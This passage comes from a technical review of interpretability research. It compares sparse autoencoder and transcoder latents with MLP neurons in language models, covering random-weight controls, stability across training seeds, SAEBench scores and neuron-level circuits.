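The RAVEL score is the average of how often an edit changes the target attribute (cause) and how often it leaves the other attributes unchanged (isolation). An edit that did nothing would score 0 on cause and 1 on isolation, for an average of 0.5. A score of 0.5 is therefore not evidence that an SAE is useful for editing.

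### Three SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues, whose experiments on artificial data had shown that good reconstruction does not guarantee recovery of the true features, then turned to real models. They trained ordinary SAEs and three kinds of control on the residual streams of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B:

- **Frozen decoder:** the decoder vectors keep their random starting directions, and only the encoder learns which of them to use.
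- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the decoder vectors can move, but only as far as a cosine similarity of 0.8 with their random starting directions.
- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder vectors stay random, and training adjusts only the latents' thresholds and the decoder.

The idea for the soft-frozen control came from observing an ordinary SAE during training. After 5% of training, its explained variance had reached 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end, but most of its decoder vectors still pointed close to their initial directions.

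These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160, in layer 12 of Gemma:

| | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

No single control tested by Korznikov and colleagues comes close to the trained SAE on every measure. In their summary, they report that the controls match trained SAEs on explained variance (0.79 against 0.85), explanation (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing (0.73 against 0.72), but these scores come from two different controls. The probing score comes from the frozen decoder and the other three from the soft-frozen decoder, whose explanation score is given as 0.88 in the body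 of the paper. The soft-frozen decoder is weaker at probing, and the frozen decoder is far behind on reconstruction and editing.

The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. In 2,304 dimensions, a random starting vector r is almost at right angles to any given feature direction v. The vector 0.8r + 0.6v is still within the permitted distance of r, but its cosine similarity with v is 0.6. The best of 73,728 random vectors would typically reach only about 0.09. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a latent in this control has almost no chance of pointing exactly along a given feature, but it can still learn to point much of the way there. When they tightened the limit to a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 with r, which allows a similarity of at most about 0.31 with the feature, the RAVEL score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68. This is better evidence that high editing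 scores do not require accurate directions.

The explanation result is easier to account for, because explanation scores depend on when a latent fires and the soft-frozen SAE has a fully trained encoder. The control with a randomized encoder did much worse, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7. Explanation scores therefore distinguish trained encoders from random ones, at least in this experiment.

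Probing with one latent is the least informative of these tests because researchers choose the best of tens of thousands of latents for each concept, and some will match by chance. The trained SAE's lead over the frozen decoder grows from 0.03 with one latent to 0.05 with five. Since guessing scores 0.5, the frozen decoder's advantage over guessing is about 15% smaller than the trained SAE's, though Korznikov and colleagues regard the gap as small.

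The team also tested whether trained SAEs differed significantly from the controls, using three training runs of each. Across both models, two SAE designs and two ways of choosing the random vectors, the trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for one-latent probing and 20 of 30 for editing. With only three runs, a non-significant difference is weak evidence that the two are equal. The editing results outside Gemma's layer 12 are of little use for this comparison because the trained SAEs scored only about 0.51 in layer 19 of Gemma and 0.53 in Llama, hardly better than an edit that does nothing.

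### SAEs trained on random transformers

Another way to test the metrics is to randomize the language model instead of the SAE. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tried this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs on the residual streams of the ordinary models and of three random versions:

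- the model as it was before any training
- a model in which they replaced every weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance
- the same, except that the model kept its trained embeddings, the vectors with which tokens enter the residual stream

In the largest model, fuzzing scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, but in the smallest model, the random versions scored lower than the trained one. Heap and colleagues also tested a trained model after replacing each token's embedding with new random noise. Its latents scored near chance, which shows that the test does not give high scores to everything.

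In the random models, latents tended to fire on only one or a few distinct tokens at every depth, whereas in the trained models, the variety of tokens that activated a latent increased in later layers. The random models probably scored high because they still give each token a fixed starting vector and carry it forward through the residual stream. An SAE can then learn a latent for the token "cat", and "the word cat" is an accurate description of it, although the model has learned nothing about cats.

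Heap and colleagues suggest two explanations for why random models have activations that suit an SAE. The text may already have a sparse structure that the random model preserves. If an input is a sum of a few directions,

x = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

then multiplying it by any matrix W gives

Wx = a₁(Wv₁) + a₂(Wv₂) + … + aₙ(Wvₙ)

A random network may preserve sparse structure already in its input, changing the directions of the features but not their strengths, so just as many are zero. Alternatively, random networks may create sparse structure. In toy experiments, passing data through a random two-layer MLP made the data easier to reconstruct with little latent activity, even when the data was pure noise. Heap and colleagues found some support for both explanations and leave open which matters more.

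Neurons in a random network can also respond to an arbitrary mixture of tokens. An SAE could split such a neuron's activity into latents for several unrelated words, just as it would for a neuron with several functions. But a random model cannot predict text, so the neuron has no function in the stricter sense of Barez and colleagues. Measuring the neuron's effect on the model's predictions would reveal this difference, while even an accurate description of the latents would not.

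### How many latents recur with a new seed

SAEs also start from random weights, determined by a number called the seed. If an SAE finds the model's own features, changing only the seed should give the same latents in a different order. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, using TopK SAEs on the output of an MLP layer in Pythia-160M. Each SAE had 32,768 latents and was trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order.

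To compare two SAEs, they used the Hungarian algorithm to match the latents one-to-one in a way that maximizes their average cosine similarity. They did this once for the encoder vectors and once for the decoder vectors. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

Two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained with different random seeds shared only 42% of their latents. Among nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in any one had no match in the other eight. For an SAE with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, the shared fraction was 30%. This fraction was lower for wider SAEs and rose with longer training. It was higher for SAEs with an L1 penalty than for TopK SAEs.

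Latents that appeared in more SAEs had higher explanation scores on average, but many that appeared in only one were still easy to describe. A good description therefore does not mean that a latent will reappear when an SAE is trained again. One of these single-SAE latents fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865. Its closest match in the other SAE had a similarity of 0.10 and fired on fragments of longer words.

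Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured the same thing for individual latents by training 96 SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2. For each latent, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a decoder vector with a similarity of at least 0.7. This rule is looser than the one Paulo and Belrose used, because it ignores the encoder. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it did so in at most 5%. The results depended on the SAE's design:

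| SAE design | L0 | Explained variance | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.83 | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.88 | 62% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.89 | 52% | 9.8% |

In the TopK SAEs, removing unstable latents affected reconstruction and next-token prediction far less than removing stable ones, even though Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable latents for every stable one. They used this ratio because unstable latents fired less often, on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable latents. The descriptions of unstable latents also tended to be about spelling, and 39% of them contained the word "substring", compared with 11% for stable latents.

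### Why latents change while their subspace stays the same

Although the unstable latents changed direction from run to run, as a group they occupied nearly the same subspace, meaning the same limited set of dimensions within the residual stream, so they were not simply noise. For example, if activations lie in a plane and point in every direction, like the hand of a clock, three latents pointing to 12, 4 and 8 o'clock can reproduce all of them. Three latents pointing to 2, 6 and 10 o'clock can too. The closest latents in the two sets are 60 degrees apart, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so no latent has a match in the other set even though both sets describe the same plane.

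Gerasimov and colleagues tested this mechanism on artificial data with 100 true features in 32 dimensions. They gave 80 features separate random directions and placed the other 20 in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly with every seed, while latents for the features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Crowded subspaces can therefore produce unstable latents, but the experiment doesn't show that they account for all the instability in GPT-2.

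If a latent disappears when an SAE is retrained, the new SAE may not have captured the property at all, or it may have divided the same activity among latents that point in other directions.

### More training data

More data reduces the instability but does not remove it. Gerasimov and colleagues trained their main type of SAE on up to 10 billion tokens, and the share of unstable latents leveled off at about 8%.

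Ghosh and colleagues asked how much data an SAE needs to reproduce the latents of one trained on 500 million tokens. They used the matching rule of Paulo and Belrose and found these results on Gemma 2 2B:

| Training tokens | BatchTopK: same partner in both pairings | BatchTopK: shared | ReLU: shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 67% | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 80% | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 83% | 29% | 47% |

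On SAEBench, reconstruction after 25 million training tokens was already close to that of the reference SAE trained on 500 million. One-latent probing scores changed little with the training budget, and explanation and RAVEL scores showed no consistent trend. An SAE can therefore share less than a third of its latents with the reference and still score about as well on most tests.

The study does not compare two SAEs that both trained on 500 million tokens, so it is unclear how far 29% is below the achievable maximum. The SAEs also seem to have started from the same random weights. In two of the three matched pairs that the paper prints, the latents have the same index number in both SAEs, which would be very unlikely with different starting weights. If the SAEs did start from the same weights, this partly explains their agreement, and a new seed would probably lower it.

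Ghosh and colleagues also prove that, as the dataset grows, SAEs trained on a fixed fraction of it and on all of it converge to the same latents. But they assume that training reaches the best solution and that only one set of latents achieves it. The clock example violates the second assumption, however much data is used.

### Whether the metrics or the latents are at fault

Korznikov and colleagues, like Heap and colleagues, describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs rather than of SAEs themselves. This reasoning is sound, because a test that gives similar scores to good and bad latents can't show that the trained ones are bad. But it can't show that they are good either, and much of the case for SAEs depends on such scores. That case therefore needs measurements that distinguish trained SAEs or models from random ones.

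Trained SAEs reconstruct activations better than every control, and their latents are much easier to describe than the latents of SAEs with random encoders. The tokens that latents respond to become more varied in later layers only when the transformer itself is trained. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomly initialized GPT-2, the share of latents that were stable across seeds collapsed, although explanation scores could remain high.

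Statistical selection has not yet added much to this evidence. In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) compared latents with artificial counterparts called knockoffs and selected 129 of 512 as informative about sentiment. The method treated the latents' values as normally distributed, although some latents are zero on most inputs. The study also did not test whether the selected latents affect the model.

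None of these studies compared the scores of neurons and latents, so they don't contradict the finding that latents are easier to describe. They do weaken the claim that the model computes with those latents. Decoder vectors confined near random directions scored 0.73 on RAVEL, which shows that researchers can make clean edits with directions the model probably does not compute with.

Stability across seeds doesn't prove that claim either. Mixed latents and absorption can lower the loss whatever the seed, so these errors can recur in every run.

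### When a neuron's second function depends on the seed

Suppose an SAE attributes part of a neuron's activity to a Korean latent and part to a citation latent, but the Korean latent is missing when researchers retrain the SAE with a new seed. The neuron has not changed, so whether it has a second function cannot depend on the seed. A latent that disappears after retraining is weak evidence for a second function, because the grouping it represents may come from the SAE's random initialization.

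The latent's disappearance in the second SAE is also weak evidence against a second function. If a single latent in the first SAE accounted for the neuron's activation of 3.0 on Korean text, two different latents in the second might contribute 1.8 and 1.2 instead. Researchers should therefore compare the latents' total contribution to the neuron on Korean text, which can stay the same even when no single latent has a match in the other SAE.

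Researchers can check the neuron's activity and effects on Korean text directly, without an SAE, so a latent that appears in only one run can still suggest which text to examine. The Arabic latent of Bricken and colleagues is a stronger starting point because it had a close match even in a second language model. However, most measurements of seed stability come from residual streams or MLP outputs, so they do not show how often latents recur when an SAE reconstructs neuron activations.

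## Neurons measured with the tools made for autoencoders

Most tests built for SAEs need only a set of units, their activations and the directions they write to, so they can also be run on the neurons of an MLP layer. Two studies ran the same tests on neurons and SAE latents. One used SAEBench, and the other measured how many units a model needs to produce a particular behavior.

### The MLP layer as its own dictionary

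Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, start from the fact that an MLP layer already has the form of an SAE. If aⱼ is the activation of neuron j and vⱼ is its column of W₂, the layer's output is

MLP(h) = b₂ + a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

This is an SAE's decoder formula, with neurons as the latents and the columns of W₂ as the decoder vectors. SAEBench can therefore score neurons without further training. The team also tested a sparser version, which keeps the ten neurons with the largest activations on each token and sets the rest to zero.

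They ran the benchmark on every layer of five models. The SAEs came from public collections and reconstructed the output of the MLP layers, so neurons and latents were two ways of writing the same vector. In Gemma 2 2B, each layer has 9,216 neurons, and the SAE had about 16,000 latents with roughly 100 active at a time. These are the results for a middle layer of two models:

| Units | Explained variance | Probing | Absorption | Explanation |
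|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B: SAE | 0.70 | 0.846 | 0.087 | 0.782 |
| Gemma 2 2B: all neurons | 1 | 0.827 | 0.000 | 0.710 |
| Gemma 2 2B: ten neurons per token | 0.16 | 0.768 | 0.000 | 0.772 |
| Gemma 2 2B with random weights: all neurons | 1 | 0.798 | 0.007 | 0.679 |
| Llama 3.1 8B: SAE | 0.59 | 0.879 | 0.097 | 0.817 |
| Llama 3.1 8B: all neurons | 1 | 0.876 | 0.000 | 0.751 |
| Llama 3.1 8B: ten neurons per token | 0.24 | 0.832 | 0.000 | 0.807 |
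| Llama 3.1 8B with random weights: all neurons | 1 | 0.837 | 0.002 | 0.656 |

In probing, the SAE scores only 0.019 higher than the neurons in Gemma and 0.003 higher in Llama. But neurons in a random network also do well on this test, so most of each score reflects little of what the model has learned. In Gemma, the SAE scores 0.048 above the random network and the neurons score 0.029 above it. In Llama, the margins are 0.042 and 0.039. Neurons therefore match the SAE in Llama but not quite in Gemma.

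Ye and colleagues argue that none of the differences are substantial, because scores vary much more between seeds and settings than between methods. But that variation includes differences between datasets, and some datasets are hard for every method, so a small lead that recurs on most datasets would still be real. They report that SAEs had slightly but consistently better explanation scores.

### The cost of keeping ten neurons

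With all neurons active, the explanation gap from earlier studies remains. In Gemma, neurons score 0.03 above the random network and latents 0.10 above it. Neurons are also no easier to explain in larger models. Across seven Pythia models, the neurons' average score fell from 0.727 in the smallest, with 2,048 neurons per layer, to 0.693 in the largest, with 20,480.

Keeping only ten neurons per token closes most of the gap, but those neurons explain just 16% of the variance of the layer's output in Gemma and 24% in Llama. The descriptions therefore apply to a layer that has lost most of its output. Probing scores also drop below those of the random network. The team did not apply the same threshold to the random network, so some of the improvement in explanation scores may come from sparsity alone.

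The high scores for ten neurons also seem to conflict with the results of Paulo and colleagues, whose descriptions of the 32 most active neurons in the same Llama model were hardly better than random ones. One likely reason is the mix of test examples. Half of Paulo and colleagues' examples activated the unit, but only two of the 14 texts in the SAEBench test do, according to Ye and colleagues. A scorer that always answered "silent" on the SAEBench test would get 12 of 14 right, or 0.857, which is higher than any average in the table.

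Such a test can hide a large difference between latents and neurons. Suppose that with a latent's description, the scorer correctly classifies 70% of the texts on which the latent fires and 84% of those on which it is silent. With a neuron's description, the rates are 20% and 92%. If the unit fires on two of 14 texts, both descriptions score 0.82. With equal numbers of firing and silent texts, the latent's description scores 0.77 and the neuron's 0.56. The published averages combine the two rates, so they cannot show whether this happened with the real neurons.

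### What the absorption and editing scores leave out

The neurons' absorption score of zero is better than the SAEs' scores, but it does not mean that the neurons are monosemantic. Absorption lowers the sparsity penalty used to train SAEs, and a language model's ordinary training puts no such penalty on its neurons. The test also covers only what a unit does in the first-letter task. A neuron that fired on every word beginning with S, and also on Korean text and academic citations, could get a perfect score. The random networks, which have learned nothing about spelling, score almost as well as the trained ones, at 0.007 and 0.002.

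The RAVEL editing scores, by contrast, are similar because the edits almost never worked. In Gemma, editing latents changed the target attribute 0.2% of the time and left the other attributes unchanged 98.5% of the time. For neurons, the rates were 1.2% and 95.2%. Averaging the two rates gives scores of 0.49 for latents and 0.48 for neurons, slightly below the 0.5 that an edit with no effect would get. These edits alter the output of a single MLP layer, so the rest of the residual stream may still carry the original information.

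Latents did better than neurons at removing spurious correlations, scoring 0.170 against 0.041 in Gemma and 0.219 against 0.048 in Llama. Ye and colleagues give this result little weight because the scores change a lot with the number of units removed.

### Neurons and latents read by a person

One author also classified 50 units of each kind from the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, in random order and without being told where each came from. For each unit, the author read the ten texts that activated it most and chose one of three categories. Two of the categories were surface patterns, such as a particular word or punctuation mark, and concepts, which had to extend over several tokens.

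| Units | Surface pattern | Concept | No clear pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| All neurons | 6 | 8 | 36 |
| Ten neurons per token | 9 | 9 | 32 |
| SAE latents | 6 | 9 | 35 |
| Transcoder latents | 16 | 11 | 23 |

The annotator found a pattern in 14 of 50 neurons and 15 of 50 SAE latents. With samples this small, the true rates could easily differ by 15 percentage points in either direction. Showing only the strongest examples also favors polysemantic neurons.

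The near tie is due as much to poor latents as to good neurons. Adam Jermyn gave latents in the 512-neuron layer a median score of 12 out of 14, whereas 70% of the SAE's latents in this study had no clear pattern. The two studies used different models, SAEs and rating scales, so it is hard to say why the results differ.

The blinding did not fully work either. In a separate task on the same units, an annotator identified 86% of the neurons from the version with no threshold, mostly by the size and variability of their activations. Accuracy for the other three kinds of unit was between 13% and 28%, and guessing would give 25%. Most transcoder latents had no close match among the neurons, so similar ratings do not mean that the methods found the same units.

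### How to test a circuit

A circuit is a small part of a model that accounts for one behavior. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares circuits made of neurons with circuits made of latents. The main behavior studied is subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. For example, after "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is". Harder sentences put another noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars".

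The team measured the behavior by m, the logit of the correct verb form minus the logit of the wrong one. They then built and tested each circuit in four steps:

1. They estimated every unit's effect on m from 300 pairs of sentences, most of which differ in whether a noun is singular or plural.
2. They put the units with the largest effects in the circuit, counting the same neuron at two token positions as two units.
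3. On 40 new pairs, they replaced every unit outside the circuit with its average activation and measured m again.
4. They did the reverse, replacing the units inside the circuit and leaving the others alone.

Step 3 gives the circuit's faithfulness, and step 4 gives its completeness:

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with no units) / (m of the full model − m with no units)

completeness = (m without the circuit − m with no units) / (m of the full model − m with no units)

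"No units" means that every unit of the kind under study is set to its average activation. If m is 5 in the full model and 1 with no units, a circuit that gives 4.8 on its own has a faithfulness of (4.8 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.95. If the model without the circuit gives 1.2, the circuit's completeness is (1.2 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.05. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0.

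Faithfulness and completeness are both necessary measures because models can have backups. If two groups of neurons can each choose the verb form, either group alone is faithful. But removing one group leaves the behavior intact, so the removed group's completeness is close to 1.

A circuit of about 200 neurons was nearly perfect on both measures, and it was roughly as small as the circuits made of SAE latents. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with 14,336 neurons each, so the circuit used fewer than one in 2,000 of the model's neurons.

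The connections between the neurons were less simple. The team had to keep about 100,000 of the strongest connections among 1,000 selected neurons to exceed 80% faithfulness, so a list of the important neurons does not explain how they work together.

### Why earlier neuron circuits were larger

The comparison builds on *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), which used the same kinds of sentences. In that paper, fewer than 100 latents explained most of the behavior, and crowdworkers rated latents significantly more interpretable than neurons. According to Arora and colleagues, earlier work of this kind put neurons at a disadvantage in two ways.

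The first was the choice to treat coordinates of the MLP layer's output, after multiplication by W₂, as the "neurons", rather than its hidden activations. These coordinates belong to the residual stream, which has no privileged basis. Suppose a single neuron detects plural subjects and its column of W₂ has entries of similar size for all 4,096 coordinates of the stream. A circuit can include this signal with one hidden unit but would need thousands of output coordinates, because each holds only a small part of it. Switching to hidden activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and the team found the same reduction in Gemma 2 2B.

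If the crowdworkers rated these same coordinates, their ratings do not compare latents with neurons either. Bricken and colleagues' explanation scores do not have this problem, because the neurons they scored were hidden activations.

The second disadvantage was the method for estimating each unit's effect. Measuring the effects directly would take at least one run of the model per unit, so researchers usually estimate them as

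effect on m ≈ change in the unit's activation × gradient of m

A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change and can be badly wrong for a large one. Llama's MLP layers use a function called SiLU,

SiLU(x) = x · s(x), where s(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

At x = −1.28 this function is at its lowest point, about −0.28, and its gradient is zero. The estimated effect of raising x to 0 is therefore zero, although the output actually rises by 0.28. Earlier circuit studies mostly used integrated gradients, which average the gradient over several points between the old and new activations. This reduces the error but takes more computation, ten backward passes through the network in these experiments.

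Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, offer a cheaper solution called relevance patching. It treats parts of each nonlinear step as constants, fixed at their values for the current input:

- For SiLU, it fixes s(x). At x = −1.28, s(x) is 0.218, so the function becomes multiplication by 0.218. The estimated effect of raising x to 0 is 1.28 × 0.218 = 0.28, which is correct.
- For attention, it fixes the weights that determine how much each token draws from the others. For normalization, it fixes the scale.
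- Where the network multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, it halves the credit for each. With 2 × 3 = 6, multiplying each number by its gradient would credit 6 to both, for a total of 12. Halving gives 3 each, which adds up to the actual product.

RelP needs only one backward pass. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested it in GPT-2 Large on sentences in which the model has to name the person who receives an object. For MLP outputs, its estimates correlated at 0.956 with directly measured effects, compared with 0.006 for the simple gradient estimate. But Arora and colleagues found that RelP had the same average error as a simple gradient method on a benchmark whose units are attention heads and whole MLP layers.

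In Llama, circuits of individual neurons were about the same size as circuits of SAE latents when RelP was used to choose the neurons, and somewhat larger when it was not. Arora and colleagues used RelP only for this choice and then tested the circuits in the original model, so errors in RelP's estimates could not inflate the faithfulness scores.

The comparison also gave SAEs an advantage, because an SAE circuit could include the SAE's reconstruction error as a single unit if the error's estimated effect was large enough. This error is a whole uninterpreted vector, and *Sparse Feature Circuits* cautions that such units "cannot be fairly compared to neurons".

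Subject-verb agreement is a narrow test, with four sentence templates and a choice between two verb forms. In the Gemma models, neurons performed nearly as well as latents. The evidence that neurons fully match latents therefore comes mainly from one model and one grammatical rule.

### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues also studied two-step questions, such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer "Austin", a model can first identify the state as Texas and then recall its capital. Researchers at Anthropic had used cross-layer transcoders, whose latents can write to several later layers, to trace these steps in another model.

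In the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, the team found 257 neurons that each contributed at least 0.5% of the combined logits of the five most likely answers. They read automatic descriptions of these neurons and picked 23 that seemed especially meaningful. The 23 fell into six groups, which matched those in the transcoder study: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

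To test the groups, the team multiplied the activations in each by a number between −4 and 4. Scaling five of the six groups changed the model's top answer in ways that fitted their supposed roles. When the team suppressed the "Texas" group, for instance, the model named the capital of a different state. Scaling the "state" group did not change the top answer.

Changing the strength of one neuron in layer 23 was enough to switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas", on most of 50 questions about different cities. The neuron's description refers to the word "is" in statements about state capitals.

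These interventions are good evidence that the model's answer passes through an intermediate step and that individual neurons can control it. They are weaker evidence about how interpretable the whole circuit is, because the team chose the 23 neurons for having descriptions that made sense and left out 234 others. The team had also removed 12 neurons by hand because they were active on every task and at many token positions, so what those neurons do is not specific to capitals.

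### Other functions of the same neurons

A small circuit shows that a behavior needs few neurons, but those neurons may also have other functions. Suppose a neuron fires on plural subjects and on descriptions of chemical processes. If the test sentences never mention chemistry, the neuron appears to detect only plural subjects, and a circuit that includes it can still be perfectly faithful and complete.

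Some neurons in the circuits may carry several functions. Neurons in Llama's gated MLP layers can have negative as well as positive activations, and researchers describe the two separately. One neuron affects agreement at the word "secretaries". The description of its positive activations is about production processes in chemistry, and the description of its negative ones is about French verb forms. Another neuron, which acts at the last noun before the verb, has one description about Spanish and Italian words and one about names such as Lamborghini. In the "say Austin" group, one neuron's description is "words ending in 'un'".

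Some neurons that seem to have two functions may be performing the same one in different settings. When the model added two numbers, one neuron contributed almost only when the answer ended in 7. Its automatic description mentions years such as 2017 and 1797 in texts about US presidents. Helping to produce a final 7 would explain both. Another neuron contributes when the tens digit is 6, and its description is about Lyndon B. Johnson, who was president for most of the 1960s. Chemistry and plural subjects are much harder to explain as a single function.

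The size of the circuits also suggests that they share neurons. If every behavior needed its own 200 neurons, Llama's roughly 459,000 neurons would cover only about 2,300 behaviors. A language model can probably do far more than that, so its circuits must overlap. But overlap alone does not make neurons polysemantic, because a neuron that detects plural nouns could serve many circuits while always doing the same thing.

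The descriptions don't show whether a neuron has several functions either. Arora and colleagues used a method that picks the best of 20 descriptions, but even an accurate description shows only what text activates a neuron. To show that the agreement neuron has a second function, researchers would have to switch it off on text about chemistry and find that the model's predictions get worse.

*Sparse Transformer* (2026) applies the faithfulness and completeness metrics to a model designed to have sparse, interpretable neurons. In one circuit, the model predicts "eat" when a hungry character goes looking for something to do. Setting the hunger neuron to a strongly negative value lowered the probability of "eat" and raised the probabilities of unrelated verbs such as "spin" and "wonder". This is consistent with the neuron having one function, but it too tests the neuron on the behavior for which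 the researchers selected it.

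## Learned features that turn out to be neurons

Neuron circuits may be about as small as circuits of latents because many latents are close copies of neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, looked for such copies in 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. A transcoder has the same input and output as the MLP layer, so researchers can compare what its latents and the layer's neurons read and write. Transcoders are also common in circuit research, and Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, found transcoder latents significantly more interpretable than SAE latents.

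### Two units per gated neuron

All 13 transcoders belong to models with gated MLP layers. As *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) explains, a neuron in such a layer has two vectors for reading its input x and one for writing its output. Its activation is

a = σ(g) · u, where g = w_gate · x and u = w_up · x

and the neuron adds a · w_out to the layer's output. The function σ is nearly equal to g when g is large and positive, and close to zero when g is strongly negative. With SiLU as σ, some typical values are:

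| g | u | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 8.6 |
| 3 | −3 | −8.6 |
| −3 | 3 | −0.4 |
| −3 | −3 | 0.4 |

A strong activation therefore needs a positive g, and u determines its sign. When g is large, the activation is close to

g · u = ¼(u + g)² − ¼(u − g)²

The neuron is strongly positive when the input points along w_up + w_gate, and strongly negative when it points along w_up − w_gate. These two directions are at right angles if w_up and w_gate have the same length. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore treat each neuron as two units, one for each sign, with separate reading directions and opposite output directions.

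Splitting a neuron by sign removes one simple kind of polysemanticity. In the agreement circuits of Arora and colleagues, one neuron seemed to respond to chemistry when positive and to French verbs when negative. Later layers can tell the two apart because the neuron, unlike a ReLU neuron, pushes the residual stream in opposite directions depending on its sign. Even if each signed half has only one function, the gated neuron as a whole could still have two and so not be monosemantic.

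### How many latents are copies

Shabalin and Piotrowski call a latent a neuron feature if its encoder vector is close to a signed neuron's reading direction and its decoder vector is close to the same neuron's output direction. Both cosine similarities must be above a cutoff, usually 0.6 or 0.7. Such matches can't be due to chance, because the closest of the 20,480 signed neurons in a Gemma 3 4B layer would typically have a similarity of only about 0.08 to a random direction. In most of the transcoders, the neuron features form a visibly separate cluster, though the best cutoff varies from 0.6 to 0.9.

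These results are for one family of Gemma 3 transcoders, all with 262,144 latents. The first two columns are for a layer two thirds of the way through the model, with a cutoff of 0.6. The last two are averages over half of the layers, with a cutoff of 0.7.

| Model | Share of latents | Share of activations | Share of activations, second half | Share of activations, first half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
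| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% | 48% | 27% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% | 53% | 22% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% | 43% | 12% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% | 55% | 22% |

Neuron features are a small minority of latents, but they can supply most of the activations because they fire far more often than the others. In the 4B model, the figures imply that the average neuron feature fires about 18 times as often as the average of the other latents.

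The share of activations rises steadily with model size in the single layer, but not in the averages. The average for the second half of the model ranges from 14% to 59% across all 13 transcoders and exceeds 50% in seven. The share of latents rises with size on both measures, partly because larger models have more neurons while the transcoder's width stays the same. The 27B model's transcoder has about 97,000 neuron features for 43,008 signed neurons, which means that many neurons must have more than one copy.

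Neuron features are almost absent from the first few layers of Gemma 3 4B but account for more than half of the activations by the middle of the model. The contrast is weaker in other models. In the three larger Qwen models, neuron features account for 39–46% of activations in the first half of the model, and in two of the 13 transcoders they are more common in the first half than in the second. Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that early neurons may be more polysemantic, which would make them less useful to copy.

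Neuron features are not exact copies of their neurons. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, a typical neuron ranks among the 32 most active about three times as often as its matching feature fires. A close decoder match alone does not reliably identify a copy. Among 238 pairs with very similar output directions, the neuron's activation usually predicted when the latent fired (median AUC 0.977), but the AUC was below 0.7 for 29% of the pairs. Prediction was nearly perfect for most pairs whose encoder vectors also matched closely.

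### Agreement with the layer's own computation

If the other latents also describe steps in the layer's computation, they should respond to changes in the input as the layer does. The layer's Jacobian is the matrix of these responses. Each entry gives the rate at which one coordinate of the output changes when one coordinate of the input changes slightly. For a transcoder, the matrix is a sum over the active latents,

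J = Σ dᵢeᵢᵀ

where eᵢ is a latent's encoder vector and dᵢ its decoder vector. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared this matrix with the MLP layer's own, using the cosine similarity of their entries. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the whole transcoder scored about 0.3. The neuron features alone also scored about 0.3, while the remaining latents scored only about 0.05. In the late layers of six Gemma transcoders, an equal number of the layer's most active neurons scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoder.

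The result shows that the other latents add little to the transcoder's account of how the layer responds to small changes. But the comparison favors latents that copy neurons, because the layer's Jacobian is a sum with one term for each neuron. The comparison also covers changes in every direction, including many that may never occur in real text. A latent could correctly summarize what 50 neurons do together on ordinary text and still score badly because it leaves out how they would respond to other inputs.

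In another test, researchers replaced MLP layers with only their most active neurons, followed by a trained linear map. The model's predictions stayed closer to the original than with transcoders, although these replacements reconstructed the layers' output less accurately. However, the linear map had an advantage because its training rewarded preserving the model's predictions, whereas transcoders are normally trained only to reproduce the layer's output.

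### Addition in Llama

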